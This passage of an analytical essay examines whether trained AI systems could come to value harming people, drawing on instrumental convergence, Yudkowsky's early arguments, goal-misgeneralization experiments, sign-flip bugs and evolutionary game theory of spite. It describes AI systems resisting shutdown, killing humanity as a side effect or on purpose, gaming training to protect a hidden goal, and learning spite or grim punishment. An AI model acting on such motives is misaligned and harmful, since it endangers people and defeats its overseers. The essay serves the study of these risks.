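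One could reply that random desires are the wrong test, because nobody trains an AI to want random things. Developers train AIs on long, demanding tasks, and more computing power and money help with most such tasks. Kokotajlo's story of how Agent-3's successor comes to value resources starts from the same premise. This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up what made convergence attractive in 2012, when it seemed to yield a forecast from almost no knowledge of the system.

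Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) also dispute goal preservation in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, and their objection bears on hostility more than the others do. They argue that an agent which abandons a goal does nothing irrational, because at the moment it gives the goal up it no longer has it, and so never fails to take the means to an end it holds. If they are right, goal preservation no longer supports Bostrom's reassurance that a friendly system will stay friendly, or the assumption that an indifferent one will stay indifferent. A reader quoted in Southan's post about the paper replies that people will probably build systems that judge the future by the values they hold at the time anyway, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't.

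### Harm as a means and harm as an end

None of these disputes affects the distinction between using people and hating them. The convergence thesis predicts that an AI may harm people when they own something it can use, might interfere with it, or are where it wants to build. It predicts no other harm, and it gives an AI no reason to keep anyone alive to make them suffer.

The convergence thesis does not address whether a system might want such things for their own sake, because it takes the final goal as given. A sadistic AI would also need computing power and object to being shut down. Yudkowsky was right when he told Caplan that an AI need not hate you to hurt you, but this only means that AI could be dangerous without hatred. Concluding that hatred is unlikely requires further reasons, which the convergence argument does not provide.

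The framing has persisted in the era of large language models. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares defended its conclusion for the case where people build superhuman AI with anything like modern methods and their present understanding. Yudkowsky said on another podcast that something very powerful and indifferent to you "tends to wipe you out on purpose or as a side effect", as Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* reports. An indifferent system can kill on purpose without being hostile, as the chess robot does when it kills the roboticist.

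Soares argued in a short 2023 post that an AI that was truly indifferent to humanity would kill everyone. He starts from Yudkowsky's point that we are made of atoms the AI could use for something else, and replies to readers who suspect that it would leave us alone. Living things contain a lot of energy. The sun has far more, but the AI can take both, and enclosing the sun to collect its energy would freeze the Earth anyway. People who have built one superintelligence could also build another, which might become a rival, so it is safer to remove them. Trade would not save us either, once the AI could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner. Horses survived the arrival of the car, though in much smaller numbers, and Soares attributes this to some people liking horses.

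Soares then considers the objection that an AI might care about us slightly, enough to leave us alone. He answers that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In the formula's terms, he is asking whether $\lambda$ might be slightly above zero. Thorstad, with his example of scruples about robbing banks, asks much the same question from the other side of the debate, and neither considers a weight slightly below zero.

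## What reasons did early writers give for not expecting hostility?

Five years before he drafted the sentence about atoms, Yudkowsky argued against expecting an AI to be hostile. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) spends about ten pages on whether an AI would hit back at a person who hit it. He chose retaliation because it is easy to explain and because he thought the same reasoning would apply to most of the other human motives that people expect an AI to have. He made two arguments, one about where the desire to retaliate comes from and one about why an AI would not acquire it later. He and others also argued that hostile goals are a small fraction of possible goals, and that the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on hostility.

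### An AI gets punched in the nose

The AI in the example is a young *seed AI*, meaning a system that can understand and rewrite its own source code and so improve itself. Somebody walks up and punches it in the nose. A human would feel a rush of adrenaline and make a fist before having any thoughts on the matter. Yudkowsky expects the AI only to notice that something bad has happened and to start working out how to prevent it. What it comes up with depends on how much it knows:

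1. A very young AI decides that it had better not stand in that spot next time.
2. A more experienced one realizes that the attacker aimed the punch. Moving won't help, because the fist will follow, so it looks for a way to block the blow, change the attacker's decision or remove the motive behind it.
3. Since human actions often puzzle it, it may ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and whether it should be punching itself in the nose every so often.
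4. Once a programmer has explained that there was no good reason, it asks the attacker to please stop wanting AIs to get punched.

Yudkowsky argues that hitting back wouldn't naturally occur to an AI under attack, because it appears only to damage a human, which the AI has no reason to want. He compares it to answering a fire alarm by changing your shirt. To see any use in retaliating, the AI would need several ideas that people are born with. One is that a person can hate it. Suppose a technophobe removes a gigabyte of memory from an AI that controls a city's traffic. The AI can see that this interferes with its traffic models, but it has no obvious reason to guess that the attacker hates it personally and isn't simply in favour of traffic jams. It would also have to see the attacker as an opponent, as in chess, and understand that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Even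 then, retaliation would probably be a bad idea, because onlookers would want to destroy an AI that had punched a human.

The example rests on the principle that human retaliation is a *complex functional adaptation*, a mechanism with many parts that natural selection built up because it helped our ancestors. Such mechanisms do not appear in source code by themselves. Yudkowsky explains selfishness the same way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved minds put themselves at the centre of their goals, but an AI's goals will not centre on itself unless somebody builds that in. He calls a resentful robot rebellion "outright silly", since humans inherited their resentment of low status from ancestors who lived in tribes where politics helped decide who ate.

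Bostrom later made the same argument about other emotions. In *Superintelligence* (quoted by Milan in *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*), he writes that love, hate and pride are complex adaptations, and that recreating them in an AI would take deliberate and expensive effort. On this view, the default weight $\lambda$ is zero, and kindness is as unlikely as spite to arise by accident.

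The biology here is hard to fault, but it shows only that a taste for retaliation needs some history that produces it, and natural selection among animals may not be the only one. Some people made a similar argument to Yudkowsky, saying that AIs could only come from evolution and would therefore end up with our instincts. He replied that he did not plan to use evolution, and that even if he did, getting a particular human instinct would require reproducing the particular pressures that led to it. For example, to evolve the human tendency to hold flattering beliefs about oneself, AIs would need to compete and cooperate, have occasion to lie, and have something like faces that give liars away. He thought this couldn't happen by accident and that doing it on purpose would be wildly reckless, though he couldn't rule out that someone would do it.

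Yudkowsky noticed that an AI might also learn to retaliate by imitating humans. He concedes that it probably wouldn't have to invent retaliation from nothing, since it would have read archives of the Internet and found thousands, if not millions, of hints that humans punch back. In a footnote he adds that a "fairly stupid AI" really might retrieve "punch back" from its memories of human literature. He doesn't pursue the idea further, remarking that an AI so insensitive to context might just as well strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more.

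The footnote was reasonable in 2001, because Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that already had goals and would read the Internet to learn about people. A large language model, by contrast, starts without goals and learns by predicting human writing, including what people have written about retaliation. It is much less clear that such a model would learn about retaliation without also picking up a tendency to retaliate.

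Yudkowsky and Soares have since defended the older view against this objection on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* they answer "Probably not", because a system can be very good at imitating humans without being like one. They recommend asking what behaviour an AI needs to succeed. In *If AIs are trained on human data* they grant that such training makes human concepts more salient to an AI, and that some drives loosely related to those concepts might survive in a superintelligence. They don't think this would help us much, because caring about people in exactly the right way is a narrow target. That is a good reply to anyone who hopes human text will make AIs kind, but it is less reassuring about spite, because a drive that only roughly resembles vindictiveness could still do a lot of harm.

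### Why an AI would keep retaliation as a means

People who argued with Yudkowsky said that if an AI learned that retaliation is sometimes useful, it would rewrite itself to retaliate automatically, because an instinct is quicker than reasoning. He had this conversation so often that he wanted to put a permanent end to it.

He answers that humans have an instinct for retaliation partly because genes can't store abstract reasoning, and partly because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, which leaves little time to think in a fight. An AI whose processor runs at two billion steps a second can work out each time, with almost no delay or effort, whether hitting back would serve its goals. Making retaliation a reflex or a terminal goal might speed up its response by 0.01%, or perhaps 1%, but the AI would then also retaliate when this harms all its other goals. An AI that judges the change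 by its present goals would almost certainly decide against it.

A terminal goal of revenge can also deter rivals, which this argument misses by treating speed as the only benefit. Suppose a rival can take 5 units of payoff from the AI and will then leave for good. If the AI retaliated, it would lose another 2 units and the rival would lose 10. An AI that decides case by case won't retaliate, since the rival is not coming back, and a rival who knows this will take the 5 units. If the rival can see that the AI values revenge for its own sake, it expects to end up 5 units worse off and leaves the AI alone. The AI then keeps its 5 units without having to retaliate.

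Yudkowsky came close to this point elsewhere in *Creating Friendly AI*, when he discussed friendship. He suggested that humans evolved to stay loyal to their friends even in hard times, partly because people prefer allies who won't leave when the friendship stops benefiting them, and can often recognize such allies. He did not apply the idea to enemies. By 2012 Bostrom had included something similar among his exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals. An agent might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal and let others verify this, because they would otherwise not trust it to keep a bargain. Shulman's agent that chooses to value retribution is the hostile version. Both depend on others being able to see an agent's goals, which is difficult when developers can't reliably read the goals of their own systems.

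A more serious problem is that the argument assumes the AI decides what its goals will be. Yudkowsky's seed AI checks each proposed change against its current goals. Modern training normally changes a network without checking whether the change fits the network's current goals.

Yudkowsky knew that the argument might fail in a case like this. Later in the same work, he imagines an evolutionary process that copies an AI, mutates it blindly and keeps the versions that win at chess. The first versions might want to win for the sake of some further goal. But that goal wouldn't improve their play, so it would disappear and leave a simple desire to win. He writes that evolution destroys any sensitivity to context "that doesn't show up in the immediate performance metrics". By the same reasoning, if hitting back always improved performance during training, nothing would preserve the connection between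 hitting back and the reason for it.

There is experimental evidence that modern training, though not blind mutation, can turn a means into something like an end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Keys earned nothing by themselves. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so a key was nearly always worth having. When the researchers switched to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed its reward.

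The same work also suggests a remedy. In another game, Langosco and colleagues always put a coin at the far end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the end and ignore the coin if it was anywhere else. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A few training episodes in which revenge backfires might likewise teach an agent to retaliate only when retaliation serves its purpose, if the developers thought to include them.

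These agents learned arcade-style games from scratch. A weaker version of the effect appears in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). A language model agent succeeded every time it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced the agent's behavior. They conjecture that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. If they are right, the useless goal need not have come from rewards in that environment.

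Rewards can also contain the mistake from the start. Developers often train a reward function on people's choices between examples of behaviour, and people choose things partly for what they expect to follow. Someone who dislikes vegetables may choose them over ice cream for their health. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that common methods do not distinguish between choosing something for itself and choosing it for what it leads to. They prove that if people choose between single steps with later results in mind, a standard method with enough data learns to reward each situation for how promising it is, whether or not it is good in itself.

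To show how much damage this can do, Marklund and colleagues describe a world with three states: a waiting state worth nothing, a costly intermediate step worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent goes back to waiting, usually for a long time. It can also stay at the intermediate step for as long as it likes. Suppose that $M$ is 100 and that the agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of leaving the waiting state at each moment. A full round then takes 102 moments on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per moment. Now suppose the learned reward mistakenly gives the intermediate step a value of 5:

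$$\text{stay at the step: } 5 \qquad\qquad \text{go for the goal: } \frac{100+5}{102}\approx 1.03$$

An agent that maximizes the learned reward stays at the intermediate step forever and earns a true reward of −1 per moment, the worst possible in this world. If the step is a reprisal and the goal is lasting peace, the agent keeps carrying out reprisals and never makes peace. The theorem covers only this small world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the goal is hard to return to and the means is easy to repeat, but they leave the general proof for later.

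So Yudkowsky's argument works for an AI that edits itself carefully and has no need to impress its enemies, but it doesn't apply to goals that come from training. An agent with such goals might still not be spiteful in the strict sense. It might value the act of retaliating, much as the maze agent seemed to value picking up keys, without caring how much its victim loses.

### How small a target is hostility?

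The third argument is that hostile goals make up a very small share of possible goals. Yudkowsky never thought they were impossible. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions AIs "with the ultimate goal of exterminating humanity" in the same sentence as AIs that want to build a 200-foot cheesecake.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page he wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital, calls a risk *hyperexistential* if the result would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that only kills us. To do something worse, it would have to want particular terrible states of the world, and far fewer goals specify such states. He qualifies this with "or at least it seems this way and we sure hope so".

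Most of the page is about how someone could hit this small target by accident. Suppose developers write down $V$, a function that captures everything humans value, and build an AI that maximizes it. An AI that maximizes $-V$ has almost the same design. If the system is fragile enough, a cosmic ray that flips a single bit of its memory could turn the best possible AI into the worst. A blackmailer could also use $V$ to find the most effective threat against an AI that cares about it. In the earlier formula, reversing the sign of $\lambda$ turns a caring agent into an equally spiteful one, but has no effect on an agent whose $\lambda$ is zero.

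Yudkowsky considers a fix in which the developers add a second term to the AI's goals, making it the worst possible outcome for somebody to write a certain meaningless code on a piece of paper. If the sign of the AI's goals were flipped, it would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. A blackmailer would threaten to do the same. But nobody would have a reason to write the code if the AI didn't object to it. The AI could work this out and would leave the objection out of its successor.

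His preferred solution is to keep early advanced AIs from representing human values in full, especially the parts about what is worse than death. People labelling outcomes for the AI can give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". A sign error would still be a disaster, but the AI would lack the information needed to find the outcomes people dread most. This advice conflicts with the hope of making AI safe by teaching it everything we care about.

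A sign error has happened in practice, with much lower stakes. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, with a penalty for straying too far from natural language. While reorganizing the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, because the penalty would have flipped too and rewarded unnatural text. But the bug also flipped the penalty a second time, restoring it. The model kept writing natural language but was optimized for negative sentiment, a result the researchers describe as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

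This model harmed nobody and made no plans, so it is weak evidence about hostility. It does show that two competent systems can differ by a minus sign in practice, as well as in a thought experiment. How often this would matter is hard to say. Yudkowsky himself observes that nobody worries that a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close in design to one that gives −34, since engineers try to prevent the error. A flipped goal is also not always cruel. If an AI's goal is to increase happiness on a scale that stops at zero, the reversed AI will have fully achieved its goal once nobody is alive.

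The larger problem with the argument is that how small a target is depends on how goals are drawn. Suppose goals are drawn like random computer programs, and each additional bit of length halves a program's chances. Carlsmith's toy calculation assumes that specifying one concept takes about 50 bits. If "what people want" is such a concept, adding it to a goal makes that goal about $2^{50}$ times less likely, which would make spite extremely rare. But care would be just as rare, since it needs the same concept and differs from spite only in aiming to satisfy what people want rather than frustrate it.

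If developers work hard to make an AI understand what people want and act on it, they supply the 50 bits that made spite so improbable. A spiteful AI then differs from a helpful one only in sign, meaning whether it promotes or frustrates what people want. That doesn't make spite likely, because developers are also trying to get the sign right, but the rarity of spite among random programs no longer tells us much. How common spite is also depends on how goals are drawn. The shuffling in Turner's theorems makes goals that favour a rival's ruin exactly as common as goals that favour the rival's success. If a model gets its goals by imitating human characters, the chance of spite depends on how many of those characters are spiteful and which of them training selects.

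Yudkowsky's phrase "most simple utility functions" suggests he had something like the random programs in mind. Bostrom made a related assumption in 2012, when he wrote that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand. But if the AI starts as a network trained to predict human writing, making sand its only concern might well be harder than giving it human-like values.

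### Indifference is enough

The fourth argument is that an AI could kill everyone out of indifference, without being hostile. Yudkowsky gives a smaller-scale case in a footnote to his traffic example. An AI that sees congestion as bad in itself, and has no wider purpose, might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic. He describes it as an ordinary traffic controller, not a fanatic, to whom it had never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad.

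People who explain AI risk to newcomers still use the argument. An AI safety FAQ answer, *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, describes malevolence as a less central worry than indifference.

This is a sensible reason to leave hostility out of an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an indifferent AI kills everyone and a 0.5% chance that a hostile one does. Ignoring the hostile AI lowers the total from 20.5% to 20%, a change much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

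But the argument gives no reason to think the 0.5% should be lower, and it works only for extinction. Indifferent AIs would contribute much less to the risk of something worse than extinction, so most of that risk could come from the 0.5%. Yudkowsky accepts this on the Arbital page, where he says such outcomes can be bad enough to make even very tiny probabilities worth avoiding.

### Which premises depended on the kind of AI

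The early writers argued for several of their premises. They explained why humans have an instinct for retaliation, why an AI in charge of its own goals would see little benefit in copying it, and how indifference could be fatal. Other premises followed from the kind of AI they imagined. They expected programmers to write its goals and the AI to supervise any later changes. They also expected it to learn about human motives from text without acquiring those motives, and thought a goal that went wrong would probably be something simple and unrelated to people.

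Yudkowsky said that some of his reasons for not expecting hostility depended on how the AI was built. He called undirected evolution unsafe and thought it could easily produce purely selfish AIs. His institute had no plans to use it, but he worried that better-funded projects might, with perhaps ten times the money and hardware of their closest peers. Evolution, he wrote, turns computing power into intelligence, and builders with enough computing power may not need a finished theory of what they are doing. Today's developers don't breed their AIs, but that description fits their methods better than it fits the seed AI he hoped to build.

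## Could machine learning produce an AI that values harming others?

Training will produce spite only if something in it favours spite. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. Harming others might raise an agent's score directly. Other agents might give way to an agent that visibly likes causing harm. An AI might learn spite from people, or it might learn to punish for good reasons and then keep punishing without them. Training strengthens whatever earns high scores, so an agent whose spite earned them could value harm for its own sake without knowing that it had ever been useful. Shulman's agent, by contrast, changed its own goals after deciding that spite would be useful.

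### Harm that raises the score

Suppose an agent can harm a rival at a cost of 1 to itself and 3 to the rival, with nothing else to gain. If training rewards the agent for its own score alone, the harm costs it 1 and training discourages it. But suppose training rewards the agent for how far it stands above the average of the others. The rival's loss lowers that average, so with $n$ agents in the comparison the agent's standing changes by

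$$-1 + \frac{3}{n-1}$$

| Agents in the comparison | Change in the agent's standing | Implied weight $\lambda$ on each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 101 | −0.97 | −0.01 |

In a group of $n$ agents, subtracting the others' average from an agent's score gives it a weight of $-1/(n-1)$ on each rival's payoff. This particular harm raises the agent's adjusted score when that weight is below −1/3, the threshold from the costly-harm test.

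An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that no mutant can beat once everybody in a population follows it. The biologist John Maynard Smith's standard version assumes an infinite population, in which one player's loss doesn't change the average payoff. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) dropped that assumption and found that players following a stable strategy act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

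Agents often play in small groups while selection compares them with the whole population. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, Ireland (2006) separates the players in a mutant's own game from outsiders who only observe its results. As the number of outsiders grows, harming the other players matters less, and the stable strategy approaches ordinary self-interest. So a training run that plays agents in pairs but compares their scores across a pool of a hundred gives them little reason to hurt each other. If the run counts only who won each match, every comparison is between two agents, so the incentive to harm remains however large the pool is.

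Ireland also gives an example of how perverse relative selection can be. Four players in two separate games all earn 2. One then tries a destructive strategy, which leaves it with −1 and its opponent with −10. The other three players now average −2, so the destructive player is above average and its strategy can spread, even though it made both players worse off and helped nobody. Ireland doubts that a firm would copy a bankrupt competitor, and adds a condition that a new strategy must at least break even to spread. Developers would presumably apply a similar condition, since they want agents that are good at something.

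Relative selection can be wasteful even without sabotage. In one kind of contest, players spend money to improve their chances at a prize, and each player's chance equals their share of the total spending. Two players who care only about their own winnings would each spend 25 on a prize worth 100. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) show in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* that evolution in a population of $n$ multiplies this spending by $n/(n-1)$. With two players, each spends 50, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. With five, each spends 25% more than players who care only about their own winnings would.

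Macé and colleagues consider a harsher rule in which only the top scorer survives. Having many competitors then offers much less protection against hostility. Suppose the agent has 10 points, a front-runner has 11 and ninety-eight others have 5. Harming the front-runner leaves the agent with 9 points and the front-runner with 8, so the agent wins. Under the averaging rule, the same act would have lowered the agent's score by 0.97.

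For any of this to affect a language model, developers would have to score it against other agents whose results it can damage. Much current training doesn't do this. Group relative policy optimization, a common method for training language models on mathematics and code, compares each answer with the average of a batch, but the answers are separate attempts at the same problem, and none can make another worse. Self-play on games with one winner, where a system trains against copies of itself, does meet the condition. Chess and Go programs learned that way, and researchers have since tried it on language models. Debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, would also meet it.

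Even when evolution favors harming others, the harm may not be spiteful. Biologists call an act spiteful only if it reduces the actor's own number of surviving offspring as well as the victim's. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) re-examines models in which animals in small populations seem to evolve spite towards everyone around them, for instance by holding more territory than they need. Those models contain the same $-1/(n-1)$ term as the table above. Patel and colleagues show that this term represents a benefit to the attacker, whose offspring face less competition, so they class the harm as selfish. Male fig wasps fight much harder when there are few males in the fig, and on this account they are extremely selfish but not spiteful.

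This is the best reason to doubt that competition would make an AI spiteful. In the two-agent case the agent improves its standing by 2, so an agent that only wanted a high rank would do the same thing, as would the fitness-seekers that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. Training cannot distinguish them from an agent that wants its rival to lose. But Patel and colleagues classify acts by their effect on offspring, regardless of the animal's motive. Their result means that competition can occur without spite, but it leaves open which motive a network would learn. The difference would show once the competition was over, because the rank-seeker would lose interest in its former rival while the spiteful agent would not.

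### Spite that others can see

Suppose two agents play the ultimatum game with 100 units, so that a rejected offer leaves both with nothing. An indifferent responder accepts anything above zero, so a proposer who knows that will offer 1. Now give the responder a weight of −0.5. An offer of $x$ is worth

$$x - 0.5\,(100 - x)$$

to it and a rejection is worth zero, so it rejects anything below 33.3. A proposer who knows this offers 34. The spiteful responder ends up with 34 times as much as the indifferent one, and nobody has come to any harm.

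Economists study such cases with a method called *indirect evolution*. Agents act on whatever preferences they have, and the ones that end up with higher real payoffs multiply. This explains how spite can be both useful and valued for its own sake. It is useful to whatever gets selected, while the agent itself just wants the other side to lose.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, work this out for pairs of players who each choose how hard to push, like two firms deciding how much to produce. Player $i$, choosing $x_i$ against an opponent's $x_j$, really earns

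$$(\alpha - b\,x_j - x_i)\,x_i$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much there is to gain and $b$ how much each player's activity hurts the other. Each player maximizes its own payoff plus some weight times the opponent's, exactly as in the formula for $U$. Heifetz and colleagues prove that, for positive values of $b$ below 0.4, a population that starts with every weight from −1 to 1 converges on a single one:

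$$\lambda = -\frac{b}{2+b}$$

With $b$ at 0.3, that comes to about −0.13, which is moderate spite. If $\alpha$ is 100, two indifferent players earn about 1,890 each. If one of them has a weight of −0.13, it pushes harder than its own interest would justify and the other backs off a little, so the spiteful player earns 1,891 and the other earns 1,879. Once both are spiteful, each earns 1,880, so selection has made everyone worse off. The first player gained only about 0.05% by being spiteful, which could easily get lost in the noise of a real training run.

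The same formula gives a positive weight when $b$ is negative, meaning each player's effort helps the other. With $b$ at −0.3, the population converges on a weight of about +0.18. The theory thus predicts kindness among teammates as readily as spite among competitors. *What to maximize if you must* (2007), a companion paper by the same three economists, proves a more general version. In almost every game, and for almost any kind of departure from pure self-interest, some amount of it benefits the player. A slight departure from the player's best move barely lowers their payoff, while the resulting change in the opponent's behaviour can raise it by much more.

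All this depends on the opponent knowing about the preference. A responder whose spite is hidden gets the same offers as everyone else. If those offers are around 10, the indifferent responder accepts and gets 10, while the spiteful one refuses and gets nothing. Heifetz and colleagues examine partial visibility for a different trait, overconfidence. It survives in weaker form when opponents see it only some of the time and dies out when they never see it. They cite several other economists who found that ordinary self-interest is stable when preferences are completely hidden.

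Agents might also pretend to be vengeful, but opponents will ignore the claim if an agent can make it without giving anything up. Heifetz and colleagues discuss the economist Robert Frank's suggestion that people reveal their character through involuntary signs such as blushing. A language model has no such signs and can write whatever suits it about its own character, so its opponents would have to judge it by its record, or by inspecting the network itself if they had tools that could read its preferences.

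This route would matter only if developers let agents bargain with opponents that learn from experience and rewarded an agent for the better offers its reputation brings in. Ordinary reinforcement learning weakens the habit of rejecting offers, because an agent that rejects an offer of 10 scores zero in that game instead of 10. This happens even if keeping the habit would have brought better offers a thousand games later. Developers would reward that reputation only if they chose between whole agents after the opponents had had time to adjust.

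Relative scoring can produce the same refusals without an audience. Among three agents, it puts a weight of −0.5 on each rival, as the responder does in the example. When the responder refuses an offer of 10, it loses 10 and the proposer loses 90, which improves the responder's relative score whether or not the proposer expected the refusal. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's idea to small groups such as neighbouring countries. They find that evolved preferences lead players to reject a wider range of peaceful settlements in favour of violent conflict than ordinary self-interest would.

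### Spite copied from people

A language model can learn about spite without competing against rivals, because people have written so much about it. Macé and colleagues consider a system trained to imitate a person who often retaliates even when it does no good. Wanting to retaliate might be the most direct way for the system to match that person's behaviour. Training on people's choices between answers could have a similar effect if the choices reward vindictiveness. Unlike the competitive routes, this one would require little change in how developers work, since they already start with human text and usually add human examples or ratings. What an imitator would learn depends a great deal on how spiteful people are.

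People seem to be less spiteful than the early experiments suggested. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) had 346 people earn points. For each point they then gave up, to a maximum of 10, participants could add 3 points to an anonymous partner's score or take 3 away. The partner was in fact a computer program and had no chance to respond. About 66% of the participants raised the partner's score, 25% left it alone and 8% lowered it. Abbink and Sadrieh's players, by contrast, had destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions. Watson and colleagues think that earlier experiments inflated the figure because they let players do harm without giving anything up, or because the only alternative was to do nothing.

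Even 8% may be too high. Of the sixteen spiteful participants who answered a question about what they had done, only nine correctly reported lowering their partner's score. The rest were either confused or embarrassed. On the other hand, the other player was repeatedly called a "partner" during the experiment, which may have encouraged generosity.

Before they chose, most participants read a made-up report of what earlier players had done. People who read about spite gave less than people who read about generosity, but on average they still gave. If models respond to examples at all similarly, some exposure to spiteful text would make them somewhat less kind and would not turn them vicious. (That is a big if.)

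Average levels of spite can also mislead, because they hide differences between people. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to harm strangers secretly and at no cost to themselves. Most people either never did any harm or did as much as they could, and they tended to behave the same way each time. A model that learns to imitate many different characters would learn both types rather than a mildly spiteful mixture of the two.

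Revenge is far more common than general spite. Part of the evidence is that people punish even when doing so cannot deter anyone. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) let people pay to punish someone who would never find out they had been punished. Both victims and bystanders frequently did so. Macé and colleagues quote a review of revenge research which found that people deciding on a punishment focus more on whether it fits the offence than on whether it will prevent another one. Vengeful people also often feel less safe than others, which is surprising if revenge is supposed to protect them.

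Wanting revenge is also much more common than taking it. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, cites a study of students in which 64% reported having wanted revenge, 19% said they had acted on the wish, and 1.6% had used physical violence. People can write about a grudge, or invent a character who acts on one, without taking revenge themselves, so a model trained on text could learn to see people as more vengeful than their behaviour suggests.

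Copying an action also doesn't determine which motive a model learns. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) found two groups among people who reject unfair offers. One group also punished players who had treated a third person unfairly, and was generous in other games. The other group didn't punish those players and was selfish in other games. A model trained only on the rejections could reproduce them equally well with a sense of fairness or with spite.

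Given the evidence on people, an AI is much more likely to copy vengefulness than a wish to harm everyone. Hostility towards outsiders lies somewhere between the two. Macé and colleagues describe it as more widespread than general spite and note its part in genocides. An AI that inherited this hostility would need some idea of which group it belonged to, and human text describes many groups it could identify with, including AIs.

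The main reason to doubt that an AI would become cruel by copying people is Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a system can imitate people well without being like them. Human raters also tend to give low ratings to an assistant that is cruel to them, so later training discourages cruelty, at least in the conversations it covers. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether any cruelty survives, since the facts about human nature don't determine the answer.

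### Punishments that never happen in training

An agent might learn to punish for good reasons and still punish far too much. Suppose two agents each earn 3 per round while they cooperate. Either can earn 5 in a single round by cheating, but both earn nothing in any round when one punishes the other. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating, because the cheater gains 2 and then loses 6. Punishing forever, which game theorists call a *grim trigger*, also deters cheating.

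If the agents cooperate all through training, they never carry out either punishment. Both policies earn exactly 3 points a round, so the scores don't favour the mild one. Suppose that after training, with a hundred rounds left, a message goes missing and one agent mistakes the silence for cheating. Each agent then loses 6 points under the mild policy and 300 under the grim one.

The grim trigger example comes from Macé and colleagues, though the numbers here are only illustrative. They add that a plain desire to punish wrongdoers may be simpler for a network to learn than a calculation of how much punishment will deter. They see a human parallel in belief systems that condemn sinners to eternal torment. Deterrence may explain why people came to want revenge, but nobody could have used it to predict that they would want endless revenge.

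Developers would run this risk with language models only if they trained them in long, repeated interactions with other agents, where the threat of punishment keeps everyone cooperating and nobody has to carry it out. Training rarely meets these conditions. Agents in reinforcement learning try moves more or less at random, especially early on, so they would often cheat by accident, and a grim policy would keep losing reward as a result. The mild policy would then score higher and replace it. Training might fail to correct punishment only in situations too rare or too serious to come up during it.

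There is also no particular reason to expect the error to produce cruelty. An agent that has never had to punish anyone may instead give in too easily. Generalization failure explains how spite could arise, but it doesn't make spite likely unless something else favors it, such as the simplicity of a plain wish to punish.

### From habit to goal

Any of these processes might give an AI a habit of harming others in certain circumstances, but that habit would still have to develop into a lasting goal. Macé and colleagues distinguish two pictures of training. In the first, the order of events matters. A network acquires rough motives early on, some of them harden into a fairly coherent goal, and the AI, once it understands its own training, behaves well to protect that goal. A motive like "harm agents that cross you" could become part of the goal. Nobody can yet say which early motives would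 survive, or whether the final goal would resemble them.

On the second picture, later training erases early habits, so the result depends on what training finally rewards and on the kinds of solution that networks tend to learn. Spite would then be most likely where the objective itself is competitive. If an AI came to want a natural extension of "finish ahead of the others", it would want the others to fall behind. If developers mostly reward the AI for doing its own tasks well, a few early contests should have little lasting effect.

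Macé and colleagues also say they would give up part of this work if, for example, networks never learned motives that refer to what other agents want, even after long training in settings that mix cooperation and conflict. A chess program can learn to take the opponent's queen without representing what the opponent wants, and that habit would hardly count as spite in another setting. Macé and colleagues expect such motives to be more likely when other agents' preferences are easy to observe. This makes language models better candidates for spite than chess programs, because language models learn about human wishes from their training text, and agents that negotiate in words regularly state what they want.

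## Why does research on suffering risks put conflict near the centre?

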